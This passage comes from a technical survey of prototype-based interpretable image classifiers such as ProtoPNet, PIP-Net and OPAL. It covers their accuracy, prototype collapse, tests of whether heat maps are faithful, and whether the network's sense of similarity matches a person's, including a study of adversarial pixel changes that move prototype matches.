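Training includes a penalty that shrinks the balls and a new version of the cluster cost, which pulls several prototypes of the class towards each image instead of only the nearest one. Projection is unnecessary because the balls already contain real patches. The designers remove any balls that end up empty, and the starting value of r strongly affects how many remain. In a version of ProtoPool with 202 balls, starting at 4.0 left only 61 with any patches to display, and removing the rest lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 81.5%. Starting at 4.5 left 188 and kept accuracy at 85.2%. If the balls are too large, they take in patches that have little in common.

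Accuracy is otherwise about the same as for single patches, at 77.9% against 78.0% with VGG-19 and 80.7% against 80.1% with DenseNet-161. The benefit showed up in a user study, where participants saw the explanations for a network's two most likely classes, without the probabilities, and guessed which class it had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, which is no better than chance. The study used only ten test images.

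This matters for debugging because a single patch may not show what a prototype represents. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, for example, ProtoPNet displayed a patch with a red throat, which suggests that it had learned the field mark. For the same bird, ProtoConcepts displayed patches with both red and grey throats, so its prototype seems to represent the grey head and the transition to the body more broadly.

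A ball is harder to edit than a point, though. If one of its patches shows a confounder, shrinking the ball removes that patch from the display, but a patch just outside the ball scores almost as high as one inside.

### Channels instead of stored patches

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) treats each channel of the backbone as a prototype, so it has no prototype vectors or separate prototype layer (*Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, 2024). Each latent patch is a list of numbers, and a channel consists of the numbers at one position in that list across the whole grid. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional backbone, this gives 768 prototypes, as in the version that *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes.

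Within each grid cell, a softmax turns the channel values into shares that add up to 1. If a cell had only three channels, with values of 4, 1 and 0, the shares would be 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The channels compete for the cell, and ideally one of them takes nearly all of it. The network then keeps each channel's highest share anywhere in the grid as its presence score p, which lies between 0 and 1. The class scores are

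score of class k = Σ p × w, summed over all channels, with every weight w at least 0

Training pushes most of these weights to exactly 0, and Nauta and colleagues report that more than 99% of them can be 0. With 768 channels and 200 species, that would leave fewer than 1,536 of 153,600 weights, or under eight per species on average. Because no weight is negative, disabling a channel can lower a class score but never raise it. An image that contains none of the relevant prototypes also gets a low score for every class, so the network can abstain.

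PIP-Net learns its prototypes before it uses any class labels. To explain why, Nauta and colleagues describe a set of cartoons in which the label is "happy" whenever the picture contains a sun or a dog. A network that learns only from the labels could represent both with one prototype, and no person would see what they have in common. PIP-Net instead starts from two versions of the same image, altered in ways that a person would ignore, and minimizes

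alignment loss = −ln(z′ · z″), averaged over the grid cells

where z′ and z″ are the channel shares of the same patch in the two versions, and the dot multiplies them channel by channel and adds the results. If both versions give the whole patch to the same channel, the loss is 0. If both split it evenly between two channels, the loss is 0.69, so training favours one prototype per patch. One channel could still claim every patch of every image, and a further loss prevents this by requiring each channel to appear in every batch of images. It does not matter how often a channel appears, so common things like sky can have a channel too. Whether sky then counts as evidence for a gull depends on the weights, which the network learns later from the labels.

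In Carretero and colleagues' comparison, PIP-Net reached 84.3% accuracy on CUB, versus 84.2% for an ordinary classifier with the same backbone, but trailed the classifier by 4.5 points on dog breeds. PIP-Net also scored higher than ProtoPNet on consistency (49.8% versus 28.3%), meaning its prototypes more often landed on the same annotated body part in different photographs. Half of its prototypes still lacked a stable part, and *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users frequently encounter PIP-Net prototypes with no clear concept behind them.

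A user can change a channel's weights or switch the channel off, which the code page for *PIP-Net* recommends for correcting biases. The user cannot swap in a better patch, because the channel has no stored vector to replace.

### Vision transformers and ready-made features

A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Every layer then updates each token with information from all the others. ProtoPNet's arithmetic works on tokens unchanged, but one square is often too small to show a whole head or wing, and a token may encode things from anywhere in the image. ProtoViT (2024), by Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, addresses the size problem. Each of its prototypes has several parts that match separate tokens, so a match can follow an irregular shape. The number of parts varies between prototypes.

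A stronger backbone can also hide bad prototypes. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained several designs with a DINOv2 backbone, a vision transformer pretrained on unlabelled images. The table gives their results on CUB with five prototypes per class. Distinctiveness is 100% if the regions that a class's prototypes highlight never overlap. TesNet, the prototype network of Wang and colleagues, uses a loss that pushes the prototypes of a class towards being at right angles to each other.

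| Design | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Distinctiveness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 88.2 | 1.3 | 12.0 |
| ProtoPool | 89.9 | 29.3 | 89.6 |
| TesNet | 90.4 | 58.6 | 81.9 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 90.8 | 66.4 | 94.5 |

ProtoPNet is more accurate here than with any backbone from 2019, but hardly any of its prototypes consistently highlight one body part. In the examples that Zhu and colleagues show, the prototypes mostly highlight scattered spots in the background, which accuracy alone would not reveal.

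Zhu and colleagues compute their prototypes by clustering rather than by gradient descent. They take the tokens that DINOv2 produces for the images of one species, discard the background tokens, and assign each remaining token to one of five clusters of about equal size. The assignment maximizes the total similarity between tokens and prototypes, and each prototype is a running average of its cluster. With the backbone unchanged, these prototypes classify 78.0% of the test images correctly, about as many as ProtoPNet did with VGG-19 in 2019. Zhu and colleagues then freeze the prototypes and train a small added part of the backbone to fit them, which raises accuracy to about 91%.

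The method depends on the conditions on the clusters, since accuracy before this last step was 9.3% without them. Equal-sized clusters are an odd fit for birds, however. A beak covers far fewer tokens than a wing, so some clusters will have to cover only a piece of a large part or combine several small ones.

Song and colleagues object that the prototypes are averages that are never projected onto real patches. A person sees the nearest training patch, which may differ from the average the network uses. Song and colleagues also found that the method needs a strong backbone and many patches per class. When they adapted it to heart recordings, it performed poorly and failed to converge on small datasets.

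### Prototype collapse

ProtoPNet's distinctiveness of 12% reflects prototype collapse, in which the prototypes of a class converge on the same part. Lin shows a ProtoPNet class in which six of the ten prototypes respond to nearly identical wing patterns. As with duplicate prototypes, an explanation that cites these prototypes overstates the number of separate reasons for a prediction, and deleting one leaves the others that respond to the same part.

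The cluster cost allows prototypes to collapse, since one close match per image satisfies it. In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that cross-entropy actively causes the collapse. Late in training, an ordinary classifier tends to make the feature vectors of a class more and more alike, an effect known as neural collapse. If all latent patches of a class shrank to one point, that point would be the best position for all ten of the class's prototypes. Real networks do not reach this limit. If every patch of a bird were identical, a heat map would be flat, but collapsed prototypes usually highlight the same region. A tendency toward the limit would still explain why they agree.

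Jia and colleagues rule out identical prototypes by construction. Their network, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes, keeps the prototypes u of each class at length 1 and at right angles to one another throughout training. (The set of all such arrangements is called the Stiefel manifold.) The score of a class is

Σ σ × max (u · z)², summed over the prototypes of the class, with the maximum taken over all latent patches z

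where σ is a weight of at least 0. A penalty drives the weights of unneeded prototypes to exactly 0, and most bird images end up with three active prototypes out of ten.

With a ResNet-50 backbone, the network reached 88.4% accuracy on CUB, compared with 86.6% for the best earlier prototype network in the same test and 85.1% for the plain backbone. Without the right angles, accuracy fell to 85.2% and consistency fell from 76.8% to 65.0%. Consistency figures are comparable only within one paper. For ProtoPNet, Jia and colleagues report 56.0%, Carretero and colleagues 28.3%, and Zhu and colleagues 1.3%.

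Perpendicular prototypes can still match the same place in an image. A latent patch halfway between two of them matches both equally well, so both can peak there. Jia and colleagues therefore add penalties for heat maps that are diffuse or overlap. The design also loses some of what made ProtoPNet's display trustworthy. It has no lasting projection and only searches for the highest-scoring training patch once training is over. And because the formula squares the match, a patch pointing in exactly the opposite direction to the prototype scores as high as one pointing the same way.

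Carretero and colleagues go further and fix the prototypes before training. In OPAL, each class has five channels, for a total of 1,000 across the 200 bird classes. A prototype is the direction in which one channel is 1 and all others are 0, and the backbone has to learn to map a useful part of the bird to that direction. As in PIP-Net, a softmax divides each cell among the channels, and the network keeps each channel's highest share. It then scales the vector of 1,000 shares to unit length and measures its distance to a fixed target for each class, which has 1/√5 in the class's five channels and 0 elsewhere. Evidence spread evenly over the five channels matches the target exactly, with a similarity of 1, while evidence in only one of them gives 0.45. Training takes one stage and needs only a cross-entropy loss.

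Their experiments separate the effect of the right angles from that of the competition. They scored collapse as 0% if the five prototypes of a class peak in five different cells and 100% if all peak in the same one. OPAL's collapse score on CUB was 1.7%. Without the softmax it rose to 77.3%, although the prototypes were still at right angles. Competition for each cell therefore seems to be the main reason the prototypes spread over the image. Jia and colleagues did not measure overlap in this way, so their results don't show whether right angles are enough in their network.

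OPAL reached 85.6% accuracy on CUB with ConvNeXt-Tiny, 1.4 points more than the ordinary classifier. Some of its larger gains reflect weak baselines. With ResNet-152 it beat the ordinary classifier by 80.7% to 76.0%, but Chen and colleagues had trained an ordinary ResNet-152 to 81.5% in 2019. Accuracy was 81.3% with one prototype per class, 85.6% with five and 84.5% with ten, and with ten a few prototypes began to respond to the background. Elhadri and colleagues note that nobody has a method for finding the best number. OPAL requires the same number for every class, doesn't let classes share prototypes, and so far works only with convolutional backbones.

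Because the targets are fixed, OPAL has no weights that a user could adjust. Disabling one of a class's five channels would limit that class to a similarity of at most 0.89, putting it at a disadvantage against all other classes unless someone also changed its target.

Lin builds the separation into the layer before the prototypes. Ten attention heads, small modules that each combine the grid cells in their own way, produce ten versions of the grid, and each of a class's ten prototypes is compared with a different version. This raised diversity, which Lin measures on a scale from 0 to 1, from ProtoPNet's 0.152 to 0.277, and accuracy from 76.1% to 81.6%. The accuracy gain is doubtful, since Chen and colleagues' own ProtoPNet had reached 80.1% with the same backbone. Diversity rose further, to 0.427, when Lin also penalized activation on the background, so the penalty contributed slightly more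 than the architecture did. The penalty requires an outline of the bird in every training image. PixPNet, which limits the receptive field, had a higher diversity score of 0.450, but its prototypes covered far fewer of the annotated parts. Lin's attention heads also make it less certain that a highlighted cell contains what the prototype matched, because they mix information from the whole grid into each cell before the comparison.

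### What a user can edit

In most of these designs, a weight is the easiest thing to edit, and changing one usually has the narrowest effect. ProtoTree and OPAL have no such weights. The table lists what a user can change in each design and which classes the change affects.

| Design | What a user can edit | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, Lin's network | A weight or a vector | Mainly the prototype's own class |
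| ProtoPShare, ProtoPool | A weight or a shared vector | One for a weight, all that share the prototype for a vector |
| ProtoTree | A tree node | All with leaves below the node |
| ProtoConcepts | A weight, or the centre and radius of a ball | As in the network it modifies |
| PIP-Net | A weight or a channel | One for a weight, all that use the channel for a channel |
| Zhu and colleagues | A weight or a vector (a cluster average) | The prototype's own class |
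| Jia and colleagues | A weight, or a vector that stays at right angles to the others | The prototype's own class |
| OPAL | A channel | Its own class most, the others slightly through the rescaling |

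## Checking that the highlighted region is what the prototype responded to

Before deleting or replacing a prototype, a person has to know what it responds to, and usually has only a heat map to go by. The weighted sum that gives the class score is exact by construction, but the heat map can be inaccurate because it is made by enlarging the activation map, which assumes that each grid cell describes the part of the photograph underneath it. Several groups have tested this assumption and found that it is often wrong by enough to mislead someone looking for bad prototypes.

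### How much of the image one cell depends on

Each layer of a convolutional backbone computes a cell from a small window of cells in the layer before, often 3 by 3. Those cells had windows of their own, so the area of the photograph that can affect a cell, its receptive field, grows with every layer. Let r be the width of the receptive field and j the distance between neighbouring cells, both in pixels. A layer whose window is k cells wide gives

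new r = r + (k − 1) × j

and if the layer also halves the grid, j doubles. For single pixels, r and j are both 1. VGG-19, one of ProtoPNet's backbones, has 16 layers with 3 by 3 windows, arranged in five blocks. Each block ends with a layer that has a 2 by 2 window and halves the grid. In the first block, the two 3 by 3 layers widen the field from 1 to 3 and then 5 pixels, and the halving layer widens it to 6.

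| After block | 3 by 3 layers in the block | Distance between cells (pixels) | Width of receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 52 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 124 |
| 5 | 4 | 32 | 268 |

In the heat map, each final cell stands for 32 by 32 pixels, or 2% of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. In VGG-19, the cell's receptive field is wider than the photograph, so the middle cell can depend on every pixel. Much of a corner cell's field falls outside the photograph, but the rest still covers 150 by 150 pixels, or 45% of it. The average over all 49 cells is 70%. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) reports the same figure for VGG-19, and 100% for most other backbones in earlier prototype networks. For ResNet-34, the same calculation gives a field 899 pixels wide. VGG-16, which has three fewer layers than VGG-19,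 averages about 52%.

These figures are upper limits. A pixel near the middle of the field reaches the cell by many more routes than one at the edge and usually matters much more, so the heat map could still be roughly right, but ProtoPNet's design doesn't ensure this. Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Keep the Faith* with a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two layers, each with a 3 by 3 window whose top left weight is 1 and whose other weights are 0, so each layer copies values one step down and to the right. The input is a 3 by 3 image with a 1 in the top left pixel and 0 everywhere else. The first layer moves the 1 to the centre. The second layer computes only every other position, so its output is a 2 by 2 grid, with the 1 at the bottom right. Enlarging that grid highlights the bottom right of the image, although only the top left pixel had any effect.

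ProtoPNet uses only the highest score in each activation map, so rearranging the 49 cells before the prototype layer would make the heat maps highlight different places without changing any class score. Carmichael and colleagues make the same point with the example of swapping the grid's rows and columns. Nothing in ProtoPNet's loss directly discourages such shifts, though nobody expects training to produce exactly this rearrangement.

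### Tracing a score back to the pixels

*This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) introduces Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which follows the calculation backwards for one prototype at a time instead of enlarging the activation map. PRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, a post-hoc method that divides a network's output among the values that produced it, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share.

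PRP first assigns the prototype's whole similarity score to the winning grid cell, since the other 48 cells don't affect it. It then divides the score among the numbers in that cell's latent patch. Each number's share is proportional to 1/(d + ε), where d is the squared difference between that number and the matching number in the prototype. Suppose the patch had only two numbers, with squared differences of 0.01 and 0.04. The similarity score would be 3.04, and the shares would be 80% and 20%, or 2.43 and 0.61 points. PRP then works back through the backbone, dividing each value's points among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions.

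A PRP map is much finer than an ordinary heat map. In PASCAL VOC, a general collection of photographs, 15 to 20% of the horse pictures carry a photographer's watermark. For one horse prototype, the heat map covered a corner that contained both grass and the watermark, so a person couldn't tell which had mattered, but the PRP map highlighted the letters of the watermark.

Gautam and colleagues then added a confounder to a training set of traffic signs by pasting a yellow square, resembling a sticky note, onto every stop sign. They trained a ProtoPNet on this set with ten prototypes per class. It recognized 100% of test stop signs with the square and 6.5% of those without it, so it had clearly learned the square. None of the heat maps for the ten stop-sign prototypes clearly highlighted the square, though two seemed to cover part of it. Deleting those two prototypes cut accuracy on signs with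 the square to 21.6%, but refitting the last layer raised it to 88.8%. Accuracy on signs without the square was 38.2% both before and after the refit. The eight remaining prototypes must therefore also have carried information about the square.

In a second network, which had seen the square on only half of its stop signs, the heat maps pointed to two other prototypes. After these were deleted, the network still recognized 100% of the signs with the square. The PRP maps explained this by showing the square in all ten prototypes, though only weakly in three. Gautam and colleagues also used the maps to sort the training pictures automatically into those with the square and those without. The best sorting methods were more than 99% accurate, so the maps contained the information needed to find the confounder.

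PRP's maps also need testing, because they depend on its rules for dividing the score, and other rules would give different maps. For example, PRP gives a large share to any number that is close to 0 in both the patch and the prototype, even if that number is close to 0 in almost every picture. Gautam and colleagues used an insertion test, which starts from a picture of random pixels and copies in the pixels of a real photograph, beginning with those that the map ranks highest. The similarity score should rise faster with a better map. Across 50 stop sign photographs, it rose faster when pixels were added in PRP's order than in the heat map's.

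### Blacking out the highlighted pixels

A deletion test removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and records how far the score falls. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues applied this test to ProtoPNet and to ProtoTree, a decision tree of prototypes, in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023). They blacked out up to 2% of each photograph, in steps of 0.1%, and measured what fraction of the similarity score remained at the original grid cell. In a 224 × 224 photograph, 2% is about 1,000 pixels, roughly the area of one cell.

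The table gives the average fraction of the score that remained after pixels were deleted, measured on the matched regions of test photographs. A value of 1 means that deleting the pixels made no difference, so lower is better. SmoothGrads, another post-hoc method, measures how much the score changes with each pixel and averages this over noisy copies of the photograph. ProtoTree's enlarged map differs slightly from ProtoPNet's because ProtoTree keeps only the winning cell before enlarging.

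| Network and backbone | Photographs | Enlarged map | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | Cropped birds | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | Cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | Cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | Uncropped birds | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | Cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

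The enlarged map is far better than a random ranking and only somewhat worse than the alternatives for ProtoPNet on cropped bird images, but it is barely better than random for ProtoTree on uncropped ones. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that cropping hides the problem, because a slightly misplaced region still falls on the bird when the bird fills the picture.

A second test shows how this could mislead someone looking for bad prototypes. Xu-Darme and colleagues used the bird outlines included in CUB and counted a patch as background if less than 5% of it fell inside the outline. The enlarged maps showed background for 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes, while PRP showed it for only one prototype (0.5%). A person who trusted the enlarged maps would have tried to remove about 70 of some 200 prototypes, nearly all of them because of a drawing error. The 5% threshold is lenient, though. In one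 example, the enlarged map shows only branches, while the better maps show branches and part of the bird. Such a prototype passes the test even though the branches may matter.

With PRP's better maps, the share of background prototypes in ProtoPNet with VGG-19 fell only from 15.4% to 10.0%, so most of those apparent confounders may be real.

In a longer version of the study, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), the group kept deleting pixels until 10% of the photograph was black. With PRP's ranking, the prototypes of the ResNet-50 ProtoPNet lost more than 80% of their score before 2% of the photograph was deleted. For ProtoTree, and for ProtoPNet with VGG-19, the same drop took about 7%. So a small area can account for most of the score even when the receptive field covers the whole photograph. But deletion shows only that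 those pixels were necessary for the match, not that they were enough by themselves.

Wolf and colleagues found a far larger gap between the enlarged map and a better one, which they computed with their method, ProtoPFaith. It uses Shapley values, from cooperative game theory. A pixel's Shapley value is the weighted average change in the output when that pixel is added to a set of other pixels, taken over all possible sets. The values of all pixels add up exactly to the difference between the outputs for the full image and a blank one. The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so Wolf and colleagues approximate the values.

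Wolf and colleagues deleted pixels from the photographs that the prototypes came from and measured how far the latent patches moved away from the prototypes. On birds, the effect was about 8,000 times as large with the Shapley ranking as with the enlarged map. It was about 1,000 times as large on dogs and 6,500 times on chest X-rays. These ratios exaggerate the practical difference because they compare distances, in a network from which the logarithm in ProtoPNet's similarity formula had been removed. With the logarithm, moving a patch from distance 0 to 0.001 lowers its similarity score by 2.4 points and moving it from 0 to 1 lowers the score by 8.5, so a thousandfold difference in distance can be less than a fourfold difference in score.

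The Shapley maps are also hard to read because they spread over most of the picture, including large parts of the background, and leave no distinct patch to crop. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the prototypes depend on most of the image, and that a faithful map may be less useful to a person than a tidy one. On the X-rays, however, the enlarged maps were neither faithful nor useful. Almost all of them highlighted the background, while the Shapley maps covered parts of the lungs as well as the heart and spine. A doctor who saw only the enlarged maps would suspect a confounder in the background and learn nothing about what the network had used.

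### Changing everything outside the box

The complementary test leaves the highlighted region untouched and changes its surroundings. If the region contains what the prototype matched, the score should stay the same. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, ran this test on every CUB test photograph. For each photograph, they took the highest-scoring prototype and drew a box around the top 10% of its enlarged activation map. An optimizer then changed the pixels outside the box in 40 small steps, each chosen to lower the prototype's score.

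They measured how far the box moved (100% minus the overlap between the old and new boxes), how much of its score the prototype lost, how many prototypes of other classes overtook it, and how far accuracy fell. The table gives the results with a ResNet-34 backbone, averaged over three training runs. "Retrained" refers to the best version of a remedy Sacha and colleagues propose.

| Network | Box moved (%) | Score lost (%) | Prototypes that overtook it | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
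|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet, retrained | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| TesNet, retrained | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 82.6 | 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoPool, retrained | 30.0 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| ProtoTree, retrained | 20.7 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 82.9 | 78.0 |

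ProtoPNet's best match lost almost a quarter of its score, although nothing inside the highlighted box had changed. The optimizer searches for the most damaging changes, so these figures show how much the surroundings can matter. An ordinary change of background would probably lower the score less.

The receptive field seems to be part of the reason. With VGG-16, whose field is 212 pixels wide instead of 899, ProtoPNet lost only 7.0% of its score. The similarity formula also matters. TesNet, which compares directions instead of distances, lost very little of its score. It did equally well when Sacha and colleagues removed its special training losses, so they attribute the result to the formula. But TesNet's box still moved by 16%, so the heat map can shift even when the score barely changes.

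The remedy has two components. The first is an extra training loss that penalizes any difference between a picture's activation map and the map the network produces when everything outside a prototype's highlighted region is blanked out. Processing each picture a second time adds about 40% to the training time. The second component takes almost no extra computation. It covers one to six random rectangles in half of the training pictures with grey or noise. On birds, the rectangles alone reduced ProtoPNet's drop in score from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised its accuracy by 2.2 points. On cars, the rectangles alone made no difference, but combining them with the extra loss reduced the drop from 28.4% to 1.3%. ProtoPool hardly improved with either component.

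### Keeping outside pixels from reaching a prototype

Retraining makes a prototype less sensitive to its surroundings, but the remaining sensitivity still has to be measured. PixPNet, designed by Carmichael and colleagues, instead rules out any influence from outside the highlighted region. Its backbone has a small receptive field, and an algorithm computes the exact field of every grid cell. The explanation displays that whole field instead of a crop from an enlarged map, so it includes every pixel that could have affected the match. Carmichael and colleagues make no claim about which pixels within the field mattered, because they regard such claims as impossible to verify.

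They report accuracy competitive with other prototype networks, but the restriction limits what a prototype can represent. For instance, cutting VGG-19 off after its third block would keep the receptive field to 52 pixels across, or 5% of the photograph, but discard half of its 3 by 3 convolutional layers. No prototype in such a network could represent a large wing or the position of a head relative to the body. This may be why PixPNet's prototypes covered so few of the annotated bird parts in Lin's comparison.

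ProtoMask, a design from 2025, takes its regions from a segmentation model, a separate network that outlines the objects and parts in a picture. It crops the picture around each outline and passes each crop through the backbone separately, so a match can depend only on what is in its crop. Unlike PixPNet's regions, these can be as large as the parts they show. But the explanation also depends on the segmentation model, and a part that it misses or merges with its surroundings can't get its own region. A rectangular crop also includes any background around the part.

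### Exact sums that do not predict anything

A third approach lets every pixel influence the result but calculates exactly how much each one contributes. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents a network made of B-cos layers. An ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, adds a constant and sets negative results to 0. A B-cos layer adds no constant, and scales each result by how closely the input lines up with the weights. For any given picture, the network's output is then exactly the sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by its own weight for that picture.

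FaCT uses concepts instead of prototypes stored as patches. The concepts are entries in a dictionary that a module in the middle of the network learns without labels. The class score is an exact sum of concept contributions, and each concept's activation is an exact sum of pixel contributions. In one picture of a school bus, the concept "yellow" contributes 4.3% of the class score. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report competitive accuracy on ImageNet, but FaCT needs a backbone made of B-cos layers, so users can't add it to an existing network.

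A weighted sum of pixel values can equal the score exactly and still misstate how much each pixel matters. The weights depend on the picture, so removing one pixel can change the weights of all the others. Suppose a score is the product of two pixel values, 2 and 3. It can be written as the first pixel's value times a weight of 3, where the weight is the second pixel's value. This sum is exact and gives the second pixel no credit, yet blacking out either pixel reduces the score to 0.

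*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) compares nine methods, including its own, in deletion and insertion tests on a vision transformer made of B-cos layers, a relative of FaCT. The B-cos maps came second in deletion, where the network kept 14.7% of its confidence on average as the top pixels were removed. They came last in insertion, at 36.9%, while most other methods scored around 80% or more. The pixels with the largest contributions were necessary for the decision but far from sufficient.

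### Encoding each part alone

Because the tokens of a vision transformer exchange information, a token on a bird's head can carry evidence from its tail. Tomczyk and colleagues measured how much existing designs rely on this exchange. For each test picture, they took the regions a network displays as its reasons and passed each one through the backbone without the rest of the picture. They then retrained the networks' last layers under the same restriction to let the networks adapt.

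They also replaced each region's pixels with the mean colour and measured how much of the evidence attributed to that region remained. Finally, they ranked the regions of each picture by stated contribution and by the actual effect of removing them, and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings agree, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives their results on CUB. ProtoPNet here uses a transformer backbone, and the bottom row shows the network that Tomczyk and colleagues built to pass these tests.

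| Network | Normal accuracy (%) | Regions alone (%) | Regions alone, retrained (%) | Evidence left after removal (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 83.7 | 0.17 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 | 82.5 | 0.11 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 | 85.6 | 0.23 |
| Isolated parts | 92.6 | – | 91.9 | 5.9 | 0.94 |

In the first three networks, a region kept more than 80% of its original evidence after its pixels were removed. The drops in accuracy are harder to interpret, because networks trained on whole pictures may fail on fragments simply because they weren't trained on them. Tomczyk and colleagues warn against reading the drop as the share of the decision that came from outside the regions. ProtoViT's regions also cover only 16% of the picture in total. With larger regions, its accuracy after retraining rose from 15.4% to 44.8%, still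 far below normal.

Their own network, IsoPartFormer, first separates the bird from the background and divides it into up to six parts. The backbone processes each part separately. The network also processes each pair of parts, because some evidence lies in how two parts go together, and lists the result as a separate reason. The class score is the exact sum of the part terms and the pair terms, each of which measures similarity to a learned prototype. The bottom row's normal accuracy, 92.6%, comes from a version of the same network in which all tokens exchange information, so isolation lowers accuracy by 0.7 points on birds. It lowers accuracy by 1.7 to 3.2 points on aircraft and cars.

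That version also shows that contributions can add up exactly to the class score without closely matching the effects of removing parts. When Tomczyk and colleagues removed the pixels of a part, the stated contributions had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the effects, compared with 0.90 when isolation was used. The 0.94 in the table comes from removing a part's tokens instead of its pixels. This is an easy test for this network because it removes the part's own terms and leaves the other parts' evidence unchanged.

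Both tests keep the division into parts fixed, although the network computes that division from the whole picture. When Tomczyk and colleagues recomputed the division after each removal, the correlation fell to 0.62, and to 0.06 for the version without isolation. Replacing the background with one from another photograph left every part's evidence unchanged when the parts stayed fixed, but changed the prediction for 21.5% of the pictures when the network recomputed the parts. A confounder in the background can therefore still affect the decision by changing where the network places the parts, and no list of contributions would reveal this.

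Encoding the parts and pairs takes slightly less computation than one pass of the backbone over the whole picture, but separating the bird from the background and finding its parts bring the total to the equivalent of about 3.5 passes. There are also more prototypes to inspect, since six parts and fifteen pairs for each of 200 bird species make 4,200, compared with ProtoPNet's 2,000.

The user gains an explanation that predicts the result of a change. Tomczyk and colleagues replaced one part of a bird with the same part of a bird from the runner-up species 1,040 times, using only the part terms. In the isolated network, none of the other terms changed, and swapping a single number in the original explanation gave the correct new decision every time. Without isolation, this worked in 84% of cases, and the part identified in the explanation as the most effective to change was the right one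 in only 58%.

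## Checking that the network's idea of similarity matches a person's

An accurate heat map shows where a prototype matched, but not whether the network matched the colour, shape or texture there. A person can judge a prototype by its picture only if they see the resemblance that the network responded to.

Hoffmann and colleagues argue that a ProtoPNet should rate two image patches as similar exactly when a person would. They derive this requirement from how people explain such judgements to each other. If one birdwatcher points out that a beak looks like a pelican's, the explanation works because the other can see the resemblance too. Someone who can't see the resemblance behind a ProtoPNet's match would have to work it out from the latent patches, which are as hard to interpret as the inside of any ordinary classifier.

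The condition fails if the network gives a high score to patches that look different, or a low score to patches that look the same. Hoffmann and colleagues produced both failures.

### Why close points need not look alike

The cluster cost does not account for what a patch shows. If a species' beak and wing are close together in the latent space, a beak prototype can match a wing without penalty.

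A network can classify a picture correctly even when the picture matches its prototypes poorly. Suppose the squared distance from a picture to the nearest prototype of the correct class is 5, and the distance to every other prototype is 10. ProtoPNet's formula turns these into similarity scores of 0.18 and 0.10. Both matches are poor, but the correct class still scores highest. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*, found a similar case with TesNet. They gave it one prototype for each of seven groups of animals, such as wolves, foxes and domestic cats. It classified about 88% of the pictures correctly, although the regions it matched hardly resembled the prototypes.

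*FunnyBirds* (2023) measured how often ProtoPNet matches unlike parts, using computer-generated birds made of five parts whose positions are known exactly. Of 1,000 regions that ProtoPNet matched in test pictures, only 510 touched a part that also appeared in the prototype's own patch. About 26% touched no part of the bird, and 18.5% covered four or five parts. The figure of 510 overstates how often the parts truly match, because a region that covers nearly the whole bird will touch the right part almost automatically. However, some of the mismatches may come from a heat map that misplaced the region rather than from the comparison itself.

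### Moving a match from the head to the stomach

To show that unlike patches can get a high score, Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on CUB with three different backbones. They took a test photograph that the network classified correctly and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. They then searched for small changes to the pixels that would maximize

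average similarity at the target location − average similarity at the original location

where the target was somewhere absurd, such as the stomach. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. The search took 40 steps and altered only the areas around the two locations. Afterwards, the head prototype matched the stomach, in one example with a higher score than it had originally given the head. The network still classified every altered photograph correctly, so a test of accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

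The heat map is accurate here, since the network did match the stomach. The explanation is still hard to interpret, because it shows a person which two patches the network compared but not why they should count as similar.

Hoffmann and colleagues also measured how often such an attack works by trying it on the five highest-scoring prototypes for each of 200 correctly classified photographs. They counted a success if at least one of the five ended up with a higher score in a different place. The obvious defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures containing noise designed to cause mistakes.

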